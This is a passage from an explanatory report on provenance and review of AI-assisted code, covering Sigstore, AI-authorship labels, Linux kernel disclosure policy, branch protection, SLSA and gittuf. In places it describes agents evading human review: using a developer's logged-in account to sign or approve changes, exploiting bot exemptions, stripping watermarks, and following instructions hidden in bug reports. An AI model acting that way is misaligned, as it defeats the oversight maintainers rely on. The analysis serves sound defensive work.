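| Dana's login account | Sign anything Dana may sign | Her monitor may find it; the provider has to restore the account |
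| A login provider | Sign as any of its users | False certificates appear in the log |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in any name | The log exposes them; the root keyholders can withdraw trust |
| Rekor | Change timestamps so that an expired certificate seems valid, or deny that real signatures exist | Monitors may notice deletions or conflicting copies |
| The root keys | Impersonate every Sigstore service | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore can't recover without regaining control |

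The scenario in the first row is the most likely. Sigstore recommends a second login factor for every account that signs, but it cannot check through OIDC whether an account has one. Workflow identities have a similar weakness, since attackers can steal a workflow's token while it is valid.

Signing also stops when the service is down. Sigstore aims to keep the public Rekor server available 99.5% of the time, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. During an outage, a project that signs every commit with gitsign would have to wait or turn signing off.

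Sigstore can expose personal information because its logs are public and permanent, and a personal certificate contains an email address. Someone who signs commits to a private repository through the public service reveals her address and the times she works, though not the code. *Speranza* would hide the address behind a cryptographic commitment and let the signer prove, without revealing the address, that it matches the package's authorised owner. Organisations can also run their own Sigstore, but they then have to maintain it.

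### What users find difficult

Of the 17 practitioners studied by Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 13 worked at organisations that used Sigstore, but only four used gitsign. Eight praised how easy signing with Sigstore was. Six complained about the transparency log, five of them over privacy. Some wanted to verify software on networks with no internet connection, and others ran into limits on how many signatures the public service would accept. Six found the documentation lacking, and only two had managed to set up a private deployment.

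These participants probably view Sigstore more favorably than average. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and referrals, and some of their companies had helped build Sigstore. Torres-Arias co-wrote both the study and Sigstore's founding paper. The study's criticisms of Sigstore are therefore more persuasive than its praise.

In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub issues from five signing systems, including Sigstore, between November 2021 and November 2025. Their main finding was that users spend less effort on keys and more on configuration, trust policies and error messages. Complaints about Sigstore's three main components fell by roughly 4 to 5% a month, which might reflect better software or fewer people reporting problems. Verification accounted for 17.5% of the problem areas they identified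 in Cosign issues. In one of those issues, a user reported that the verification instructions left out the certificate identity.

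## Labels that mark a change as AI-written

A developer's signature on a commit looks the same whether the developer or an agent wrote the code. Projects that want to tell the difference usually rely on AI-authorship labels, most of which are plain text that nobody checks.

### Trailers, accounts and notes

The usual place for a label is a trailer, a structured line at the end of a commit message. For the path-check patch, the message might read:

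```
Fix crash on relative paths

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.org>
```

Projects and tools use different trailers, which are lines at the end of a commit message, to mark AI involvement. `Co-authored-by` names the agent as a second author, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add such a line with an Anthropic email address. `Generated-by` implies that the AI produced the change. The agent's software often writes the trailer, but the developer can delete it before pushing the commit, as can a maintainer when accepting the change. Once the commit is in the shared history, nobody can delete the line unnoticed, because the hashes would change.

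An agent's own account is better evidence, because the hosting platform checks the login, but many agents don't have one.

A contributor can also describe the AI's role in the pull request, with details such as which functions the agent wrote and what the developer tested. But copying the repository doesn't copy this description, and the contributor can edit it later. Linux developers mostly send patches by email, so they would put the same information in the cover letter, a message that introduces a series of patches.

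### Session records

Some agents' software records the whole session. For example, Copilot's cloud agent links its session logs to its commits. A full record includes the developer's instructions, the agent's replies and the commands it ran.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) published the full record of a 21,000-line program that Claude models wrote over 210 commits, 25 sessions and 678 user instructions. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, the program's tests caught an error in the code before the commit, and the commit history shows none of these errors.

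The agent's explanations in a session record can be wrong too. Leith found that Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. These figures come from a single program, but they suggest that an investigator should treat an agent's stated reason for a change as a lead to check.

Whoever stores the record can usually delete or rewrite it. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) tests publishing a hash of each recorded step on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can then detect whether the operator later rewrote, backdated or deleted a step. The method can't detect a session that the operator invented before publishing the hash. The trial covered only 50 simulated entries and 14 on a public test network, and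 Santos recommends existing services such as Sigstore's Rekor to anyone who only needs a timestamp.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the code itself. Many methods adjust the model's choice of each word as it writes, which requires access to the model's internals. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) instead adds a watermark through the model's instructions, which tell it to start variable names and comments with letters from a "green list" selected by a secret key. The researchers estimate that 52–62% of names in ordinary code would start with such letters anyway. The detector counts the names that do and calculates how likely that count is by chance.

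Suppose 55% of names ordinarily start with green letters. The probability that all 20 names in a new file would do so by chance is 0.55^20, or about 1 in 156,000, if the names are independent. But the path-check patch contains only two names, `path` and `base`, and both were in the code before the agent touched it. Even if both start with green letters, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.55^2, or about 30%, so this kind of watermark can't identify the author of a one-line fix.

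On short benchmark programs, the detector identified more than 90% of watermarked code in most configurations while wrongly flagging 1–5% of unmarked code. About 90% of the watermarked programs worked correctly. A developer could presumably remove the watermark by deleting comments and renaming variables, which an agent can do in seconds.

| Label | Who writes it | Who can remove it | What anyone can verify |
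|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | The developer or the agent's software | The developer before pushing, or a maintainer when merging | Nothing, unless the agent's service signed the commit |
| Agent account | The agent's service, through its login | Anyone who rewrites the commit during a merge | The platform's login record or signature |
| Note in a pull request or cover letter | The contributor | The contributor can edit a pull request; sent email is harder to change | Nothing |
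| Session record | The agent's software | The service, or sometimes its customer | That nobody altered it later, if a public log holds its hash |
| Watermark | The model, under its operator's settings or instructions | Anyone who rewrites the code | A statistical match, for whoever holds the key |

### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for signs of agents in World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and removed duplicate copies of projects before counting. They looked for four kinds of trace and checked samples by hand, 495 items in all. The table shows how often the checked detections in the latest snapshot were correct:

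| Trace | Example | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | OpenHands | 100% of 92 |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 90.5% of 95 |
| Tag on a developer's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` | 92.0% of 50 |

Some of the false detections came from people named Claude. The percentages don't show how many AI-written commits the search missed, and nobody knows that number.

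Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of the commits that could be identified. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Most of Claude Code's visible commits can therefore be identified only by a line in the message, which the developer could have deleted.

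In December 2024, 92,276 projects had a GitHub Copilot configuration file, but Copilot left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits. This is probably because developers accept its suggestions in their editor and commit the result under their own names. Copilot's separate cloud agent is easy to find, with 1,127,201 commits across 85,739 projects in the October 2025 snapshot.

A configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used the tool. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 snapshot, 63.6% had at least one commit that named Claude. The rest may have used Claude without labeling their commits, or may not have used it at all.

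Counting pull requests gives a very different ranking of agents. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts from the October 2025 snapshot with AIDev, a separate collection of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot (cloud agent) | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
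| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the low commit counts for Codex and Cursor to squash merging, which can drop the agent's name along with its original commits. The search terms probably matter too, since for Codex the census accepted only commits that contained "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli".

In projects with at least one AI-labelled commit, the share of commits with an AI label rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by ordinary bots. Khosravani and Mockus want a standard AI label in Git commits so that users can trace where code came from. The Linux kernel project introduced one in 2026 and agreed to drop it within eight months.

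### Guessing from the code alone

When a label is missing, a classifier can estimate from the code whether an AI wrote it. Some classifiers measure how predictable the code is to a language model, while others look for a uniform style or repeated sequences of words.

In real projects, AI-written code may be hard to tell from human-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on more than 50 measures, such as complexity and style, and found much smaller differences than earlier laboratory studies had.

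To find AI-written code for this comparison, the researchers searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited a tool such as ChatGPT. They collected 19,816 files. Even with an explicit comment to go on, their filters made mistakes:

| Filter | Wrongly accepted, per 100 accepted files | Wrongly rejected, per 100 rejected files |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 12 | 5 |
| AI classifier, for files the rules couldn't settle | 15 | 7 |

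A classifier that sees only the code has a harder task. Error rates that are tolerable in research also become a problem when a project uses the result to accuse someone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are AI-written, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 AI-written patches and 45 human-written ones, so a third of the accusations would be false. PromptMark's detector reached roughly that accuracy on code with a watermark, which ordinary AI-written code doesn't have.

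Kernel developers have had the same difficulty without a classifier. In a July 2026 exchange on the kernel mailing list, Vlastimil Babka of SUSE wrote that a contributor can deny using AI, and that even when the signs are obvious "there is no definite proof". Babka thought this had probably already happened in the kernel's memory-management code.

### Only humans may sign off

The kernel has long required contributors to take responsibility for their patches by adding a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The contributor certifies that she wrote the code and may submit it under the project's licence, that she based it on work whose licence allows this, or that she received it from someone who certified the same. She also accepts that the project will keep a public record of her contribution.

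An agent can type this line but can't take legal responsibility for it. LWN traces kernel developers' debate over AI-written patches to a June 2025 talk in which Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, described using a language model to write a patch. In the discussion of a July proposal, *(AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025), Konstantin Ryabitsev argued that details of AI use belonged in the cover letter, not in the permanent commit message. The kernel project adopted that view more than a year later.

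Maintainers discussed the question at their 2025 summit in Tokyo. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the discussion was followed by a promise to write down a policy, but no commitment to enforce it. Levin's draft, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, also included a notice telling AI tools that they must read the policy before contributing.

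In January 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes asked for wording against low-quality AI submissions. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, doubted that a document would help, replying that the people who send such submissions don't label their patches. Torvalds merged the policy on 10 February for Linux 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

The policy, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by` lines because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure that it meets the licence requirements, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility. Contributors were also supposed to name the AI tool and model, along with any specialised analysis tools:

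```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Here `coccinelle` and `sparse` are code-analysis programs. Contributors didn't have to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

Git enforces neither part of the policy, and an agent on Dana's computer can still add a sign-off in her name. Under the policy, Dana is responsible for the patch, but the sign-off can't show that she read it.

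### July 2026: what is the tag for?

On 1 July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) asked in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* why the project needed to know which model had helped with a change. Brauner complained that the Git history was becoming "a free advertising platform" for AI companies and proposed a plain `Assisted-by: LLM` label, but would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether.

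In a reply to Brauner, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruling went against a particular model, the project could find the commits that might be affected. And if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw, developers could look for that flaw in the patches it had helped write. Corbet wouldn't predict whether naming the model would ever be useful for either purpose.

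The second reason applies to the path-check patch. If one model often replaced `commonpath` with `startswith`, reviewers could search the labels for that model's name to find patches to examine again. They could also search the code for `startswith`, which would find unlabelled patches too, but they would first need to know what the flaw looks like.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had a more immediate use for the tag. In a reply that Koolstra (2026) quotes, he said he had no interest in the model's name but wanted to know when a contributor had used AI so that he could review the patch accordingly. He already found this information useful for many patches and wanted the project to get more people to follow the rule.

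Other developers thought a reviewer needed to know what the AI had done. Suggestions in a thread that Pinchart (2026) answered ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". In a later reply, Chehab (2026) quotes a more serious version that Ryabitsev had taught an agent to write, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This label gives a reviewer more information than a model's name does.

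Some developers might not be able to name the model. Theodore Ts'o noted, in a message Chehab also quotes, that they might be using an unreleased product whose name was still secret.

Compliance was poor throughout. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first release candidate (test version) of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Later that month, he circulated a version of Brauner's patch with a note that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

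In August Torvalds merged a compromise for Linux 7.3 that removed the model's name from the tag. This dealt with the complaint about advertising, but both of Corbet's reasons depended on the name. A search for `Assisted-by: LLM` can't separate patches made with a faulty model from those made with other models.

### October 2026: the tag goes

In September Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for the unusually large second release candidate of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could settle the question. But counting the tags would have given only a minimum number of AI-written patches, because so many patches were unlabelled.

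About 30 developers discussed the tag at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on LWN's report of the meeting, reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate carried the tag, or about 10%. It also reports a guess by Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since someone who uses AI may not use it for every patch, but the gap is too large for a reviewer to assume that an unlabelled patch is human-written.

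Some contributors had never read the rule requiring a tag on AI-assisted changes. Others ignored it, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use AI. Torvalds worried that a mandatory tag might discourage people from using the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide which contributors to spend time on. The meeting agreed to drop the requirement.

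Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the tag. On the mailing list, Laurent Pinchart objected that the project still needed a way to set expectations about AI use. Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers and write in assembly language. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Torvalds believes developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it.

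Torvalds's argument is strong as a standard for accepting patches. The `startswith` line is wrong whoever wrote it, and an `Assisted-by` tag wouldn't identify the error for a reviewer. The argument is weaker as an answer to Pinchart, who had suggested in July that contributors describe their AI use somewhere outside the permanent history, because his suggestion doesn't forbid any tool.

Early reports disagreed about whether Linux had already dropped the tag. On 15 October, Posch (2026) announced the removal in the headline, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, but described it in the text as only "certain to proceed". Linuxiac cautioned a day later that the patch was still a proposal. By 5 November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer had an attribution section, so Torvalds had presumably merged the change for Linux 7.4.

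The ban on sign-offs by agents remains, as does the submitter's full responsibility for the patch. Maintainers also still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and the summit suggested the cover letter as the place to say so. The documentation now includes a procedure for agents that find and fix bugs:

- The agent should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
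- It has to write a fix and check that it works.
- It has to state plainly if it couldn't build or test the fix, or couldn't reproduce the bug.
- It must never send anything itself, and leaves the result for a person to review.

A plain statement that nobody tested a fix is probably more useful to a reviewer than the old tag. Nothing verifies either one, but the reviewer can at least test the fix.

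Torvalds wrote in his 8 November announcement of the kernel release *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026) that AI had driven many of the fixes, and that people could take this for granted from now on.

### Copyright

The strongest objection to dropping the tag may be legal. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) points out that purely AI-generated material can't be copyrighted in the United States. The US Copyright Office expects an applicant to identify the human-written parts of a mixed work. Linux's licence, the GPL, requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. The post argues that nobody will be able to enforce the licence if nobody can tell which parts of Linux are AI-written.

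That conclusion goes too far. People wrote much of the kernel before coding agents existed, and missing labels on new patches don't affect the copyright in that code. The post concedes that the courts haven't settled the question. But the problem could grow as AI-written code replaces older code, and years later a note in a cover letter is harder to match to a particular line than a trailer in the commit.

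Brauner saw a legal risk in the labels themselves, because they attach an "undefined legal status" to the code. But removing a label only makes the affected code harder to find if a court rules against it, since the removal doesn't change how the code was written.

### Kubernetes and projects that ban AI code

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, published a policy in 2026 that keeps AI disclosure out of the commit history. According to an LWN report that Pinchart quoted to the kernel developers, contributors must disclose AI assistance but may not list an AI as co-author or add `Assisted-by` trailers. Reviewers learn about the AI when they need to know, and the project's history doesn't advertise AI companies. But someone who later has only a copy of the repository can't search it for AI-written commits.

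Other projects, such as the browser engine Servo, ban AI-written code. Posch claims that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted it, but gives no count.

| Policy | May a contributor use AI? | Disclosure to reviewers | Label in the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | Yes | Through the tag | Tool and model |
| Linux 7.3 | Yes | Through the tag | `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| Linux since the October decision | Yes | Suggested, in the cover letter | Not required |
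| Kubernetes | Yes | Required | Forbidden |
| Servo | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

A ban avoids the copyright question as long as people obey it, and it lets maintainers reject an obviously AI-written patch without a long argument. But it is no easier to enforce than a labelling rule, because a contributor can still deny using AI. Contributors who break the ban also have a strong reason to remove any label their agent adds. A project with a ban may therefore receive fewer AI-written patches than one without, but be less likely to recognise them.

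## Rules that require human review before merging

Maintainers often can't tell whether an agent wrote a patch, but they can require a second person to approve every patch before it is merged. The hosting platform enforces that rule, and a few settings determine whether it can be bypassed.

### Protected branches

Suppose the file server's administrator protects the `main` branch on GitHub and requires one approval. GitHub then refuses direct pushes to `main`, and it won't merge a pull request until someone with write permission approves it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings that matter most, all of them optional:

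| Setting | What can happen if it is off |
|---|---|
| Required approvals | A pull request merges with nobody's approval |
| Dismiss stale approvals | Someone adds code after the approval, and it merges unread |
| Require approval of the most recent push | A reviewer adds code to a colleague's pull request and then approves it |
| Require review from code owners | Anyone with write permission can approve a change to sensitive files |
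| Do not allow bypassing | Administrators merge without approval |

Stale approvals are a particular risk with agents, which may push new commits each time a reviewer comments. Suppose Lee, a colleague of Dana's, approves a repair that keeps `commonpath`, and the agent then replaces it with `startswith` in response to another comment. If the project dismisses stale approvals, GitHub cancels Lee's approval because the diff has changed. Otherwise the approval still counts. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker can change the code after approval, just before the merge.

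Code owners are the people or teams responsible for particular files. A project names them in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

```
*                  @example/developers
/server/paths.py   @example/security
/.github/          @example/admins
```

GitHub uses the last matching line, so a change to the path check goes to the security team. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, one owner's approval is enough, however many the line names. A typo is easy to overlook and could leave the path check without an owner, because GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist. The file also needs an owner, which the last line provides if `CODEOWNERS` is in the `.github` folder. Without one, anyone who could get an ordinary change approved could remove the security team from the file.

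GitHub's newer rulesets are more flexible. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a project can require approvals from up to 15 teams, depending on which files a change touches, and up to ten approvals from each team. A ruleset can also require a pull request without requiring approval, so a policy that all changes go through pull requests does not guarantee that anyone has approved them.

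Even with bypassing forbidden, an administrator can switch off the review rule, push a commit and switch the rule back on.

### SLSA's four source levels

The Source track of SLSA, the supply-chain specification, gives outsiders a way to check which rules a project enforced. SLSA defines four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system |
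| 2 | Preserve the branch's history and record who changed it, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | Enforce the project's own documented rules on its protected branches and tags |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

At Level 3, projects choose their own rules, so a project could presumably reach it by requiring every change to pass its tests. Level 4 is the first to require review. While drafting the track, SLSA (2025) acknowledged that two-party review was controversial among its contributors. It called the rule the strongest control against many kinds of unauthorised source change, but placed it at the top level because projects with a single maintainer would find it hard to meet.

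The track also forbids moving or deleting tags, the names that mark particular versions. In March 2025 an attacker used a leaked token to move almost all the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component for CI workflows, to one malicious commit. About 23,000 repositories used the component, and those that fetched it by tag during the attack ran code that printed their secrets in build logs.

The host issues two kinds of attestation about a commit. Source provenance contains the detailed evidence, such as who reviewed the change and how the host confirmed their identities, in a format that SLSA lets each host choose. A source verification summary is shorter and has a standard format, so a user's software can read it without knowing how that host records reviews. It gives the commit's hash, the repository and the highest SLSA level the commit meets. A project can add its own claims, which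 must start with `ORG_SOURCE_`.

The specification's list of permitted level values stops at 3, which looks like an oversight. An issuer that followed the list strictly couldn't report Level 4.

A project can claim a control only for as long as the control operates without a lapse. Suppose the file server starts requiring two-person review in March, and in November an administrator turns the rule off for an hour to push an urgent fix. That push breaks the continuity, and the project can claim the control again only from the first revision made after the rule is back on. If the host reports honestly, this exposes brief lapses that the repository itself would not show.

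### Checking the rules without trusting the host

The hosting service keeps review rules in its own database, outside the Git repository, so an attacker who takes over the host or an administrator's account can change them. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes a June 2018 attack on the Linux distribution Gentoo. An administrator had reused a leaked password, and the attacker used it to remove the project's developers from GitHub and push commits containing commands to delete users' files. Branch protection couldn't have helped much, because the attacker had the administrator role that controls it.

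A dishonest host can also point `main` back at an old version with a known flaw. The branch name is an unsigned pointer to a commit, and every signature in the old version is still valid.

gittuf is a tool that puts the rules and the evidence in the repository itself. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*. For the path-check patch it would work like this:

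1. The project's owners sign a policy that any two of Dana, Lee and Kim must authorise a change to `main`. The policy can require several owners to sign any later change to it, so one administrator can't switch it off.
2. Lee approves the patch by signing a statement with three items: the branch name, the commit that `main` points to now, and the hash of the complete set of files after the merge.
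3. Dana merges the patch and signs an entry in a log that records each movement of the branch. Every entry contains the hash of the previous one.
4. When Kim fetches the changes, her copy of gittuf checks the log and the signatures against the policy that was in force at the time.

If an agent edits a patch after a reviewer signs it, the hash of the files changes and the approval no longer matches. Nobody can reuse the approval later either, because `main` will no longer be at the commit the approval names. If a check fails, the person who ran it can revoke the bad entry and restore the last valid version, as long as they have permission to push.

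In tests on the repositories of Git and Kubernetes, gittuf added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.6 seconds to verify each push. Checking 1,000 pushes to Kubernetes, with separate rules for 30 groups of files, took almost seven minutes. Yelgundhalli and colleagues, who designed gittuf, argue from analysis rather than tests that it would have protected against seven past attacks, including those on PHP and Gentoo. Their argument assumes that the attackers didn't have enough of the developers' keys.

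OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) described the tool as a beta. A few open-source projects use it, including gittuf itself, and Bloomberg was running a pilot when the paper appeared. It gives full protection only if every developer on a project uses it, and GitHub's merge button doesn't produce the signed log entry the tool needs. GitHub could fix this by signing entries with its own key.

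gittuf also can't tell a person from an agent. According to its design document, gittuf identifies people by their signing keys and ignores the names in commits. An agent that can use Dana's key therefore counts as Dana, and a policy that lists a bot's key lets the bot supply one of the two signatures.

### Two trusted people and an agent

SLSA Level 4 distinguishes people from machines. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes. Either the uploader and the reviewer must be two different trusted people, or two trusted people must review the change. Both people must agree to the final version. The requirements don't mention AI agents, so applying them to agents, as this section does below, is inference.

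**Dana submits the agent's code under her own name, and Lee approves.** This meets Level 4 as written, since Dana and Lee are both trusted people. But the rule gives less assurance than it did when developers wrote their own patches and had at least seen every line. Dana may have submitted this one unread, in which case only Lee looked at `startswith`. If the agent used Dana's login while she was away, it is doubtful that she agreed to the change, yet the host's records would look the same.

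**The agent submits from its own account, and only Dana, who prompted it, approves.** This fails because the agent isn't human, so only one trusted person has agreed. If the agent is instead treated as Dana's tool, the change still fails because Dana is both uploader and reviewer.

The choice between those two views does matter if Lee approves the change. If the agent is Dana's tool, Dana is the uploader, Lee is the reviewer, and the change passes. If the agent is the uploader, Lee is the only trusted person who has agreed to the change, so Dana has to approve it too. A cautious project would ask for approval from both Dana and Lee.

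**The project makes the agent a "trusted robot".** SLSA lets a project permanently exempt such a robot's merges from two-person review. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. The project must define where the robot may act and ensure that nobody can "unilaterally" influence its identity or codebase. On GitHub, an administrator could implement the exception by adding the agent's app to a ruleset's bypass list. GitHub (2023) shows how to keep such an exception narrow by using one ruleset that lets a bot skip the tests and another, with no exceptions, that requires a pull request.

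Under a literal reading, an agent that follows one person's prompts might meet the condition. Dana can't change the program behind a commercial agent or take over its account, and prompts are only inputs, which Dependabot also takes.

But Dependabot's inputs mostly determine which version of a package it proposes, while a prompt can determine every line an agent writes. Dana could explicitly ask for the `startswith` test, and the exception would let it merge into `main` without another person seeing it. Level 4 is meant to prevent one person from making such a change. For that purpose, a prompt functions like an ordinary bot's code, so an agent that one person can steer shouldn't qualify for the exception. Copilot's agent is a clear example, since GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that the agent acts on a comment from anyone with write access.

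A more restricted agent might qualify. A project could keep a fixed prompt in a file that needs two approvals to change, run the agent on a schedule, and limit it to a few folders. But the agent might still read bug reports or web pages where an outsider has hidden instructions, so the project would also have to control what the agent reads.

### Approving a change you asked for

GitHub and GitLab both try to stop people from approving work they asked an agent to do, but in different ways. If Dana asks Copilot for a pull request, GitHub doesn't count her approval of it. Her teammate Lee's approval is enough if the project requires one. A cautious project that requires two also needs a third person's approval. If Dana and Lee are the whole team, they could require one approval and rely on Dana to add hers voluntarily.

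GitHub's stated rule covers only the person who asked for the pull request. Lee could add a comment telling Copilot to change the path check, and then approve the result. Requiring approval from someone other than whoever made the most recent push might not prevent this, because Copilot made the push. The rule also applies only to Copilot. If another company's agent opens a pull request from its own account, GitHub may have no record of whose prompt the agent followed, and the project would have to keep that person from approving.

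GitLab names the person who started an agent as the author of the agent's merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request). The agent works with a composite identity, a login token that combines its account with that person's. GitLab's *Composite identity* treats prompting an AI system to write code as "equivalent to writing the code yourself" for compliance purposes. It cites security and accounting standards such as SOC 2 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which typically require different people to write and approve a change. By default, GitLab doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests, so that person can't approve what the agent wrote.

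GitLab's method also has gaps. *Composite Identity*, a guide for GitLab's own developers, explains that when an agent pushes a commit through Git, the agent is the author and the person who prompted it is the committer. A project must turn on a setting to bar committers from approving. Without it, Lee could presumably prompt the agent to add commits to Dana's merge request and then approve them. When an agent runs on a schedule, GitLab lists no human, so neither rule excludes the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

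Administrators can now reduce human review further by letting Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. This option has been available since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though Copilot still couldn't be one of SLSA's two trusted people.

### What an approval record contains

A GitHub approval links a reviewer's account to the diff at the time of approval, while a gittuf approval links a signing key to a starting commit and a resulting set of files. For the path-check patch, either record would show that Lee's account or key was used to approve the version with `startswith`, but not whether Lee understood it.

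The record might not even show that Lee was at the keyboard, since an agent or a thief could approve through a browser that was still logged in. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* include an option to reduce that risk by making reviewers log in again before they approve.

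## What human reviewers catch and how much they can read

The reliability of an approval depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice a flaw. Researchers have measured this by giving developers code with planted vulnerabilities. Many developers missed them, especially when nobody had mentioned security.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers didn't tell them at first that the study was about security. Each participant reviewed a version with one of two flaws. One version put a user's input straight into a database query, so an attacker could change what the query does (SQL injection). The other accepted a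 number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again:

| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

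Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, but SQL injection is a textbook example. Participants most often said they found it because it is common and easy to notice. Reviewers had to think of the attack themselves to find the unchecked number. Some participants never did, because they mistook an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted for the vulnerability.

A second experiment tested whether better instructions help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants a 160-line Java change for registering website users. It had two flaws: it could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function.

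| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking participants for a security review greatly improved detection, but the checklists produced no statistically significant further improvement. The paper says the request made detection "eight times" more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of participants who found MD5 roughly tripled. Even with a checklist written for this change, more than half of participants missed the logged password.

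Asking reviewers to focus on security takes almost no effort, but they may not do it unprompted. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that most developers didn't immediately report focusing on security during code review.

Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when they are asked to look for them. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers checked a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

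These percentages don't transfer directly to a real project. Participants in the two online experiments were volunteers who had never seen the code before, and nothing depended on the result. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, only 165 finished it. A maintainer might do better if they know the file server well, or worse if they have 30 other patches waiting.

### Why `startswith` can pass an attentive reviewer

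The path-check patch is more like the unchecked number than SQL injection, because nothing in the line looks dangerous. `path.startswith(base)` reads almost like an English description of what the server should check, and a reviewer who tries `/srv/data/report.txt` and `/etc/passwd` gets the right answer for both. To find the flaw, she has to think of a directory like `/srv/data-old`, but nothing in the diff points to one because that directory exists on the server, not in the code.

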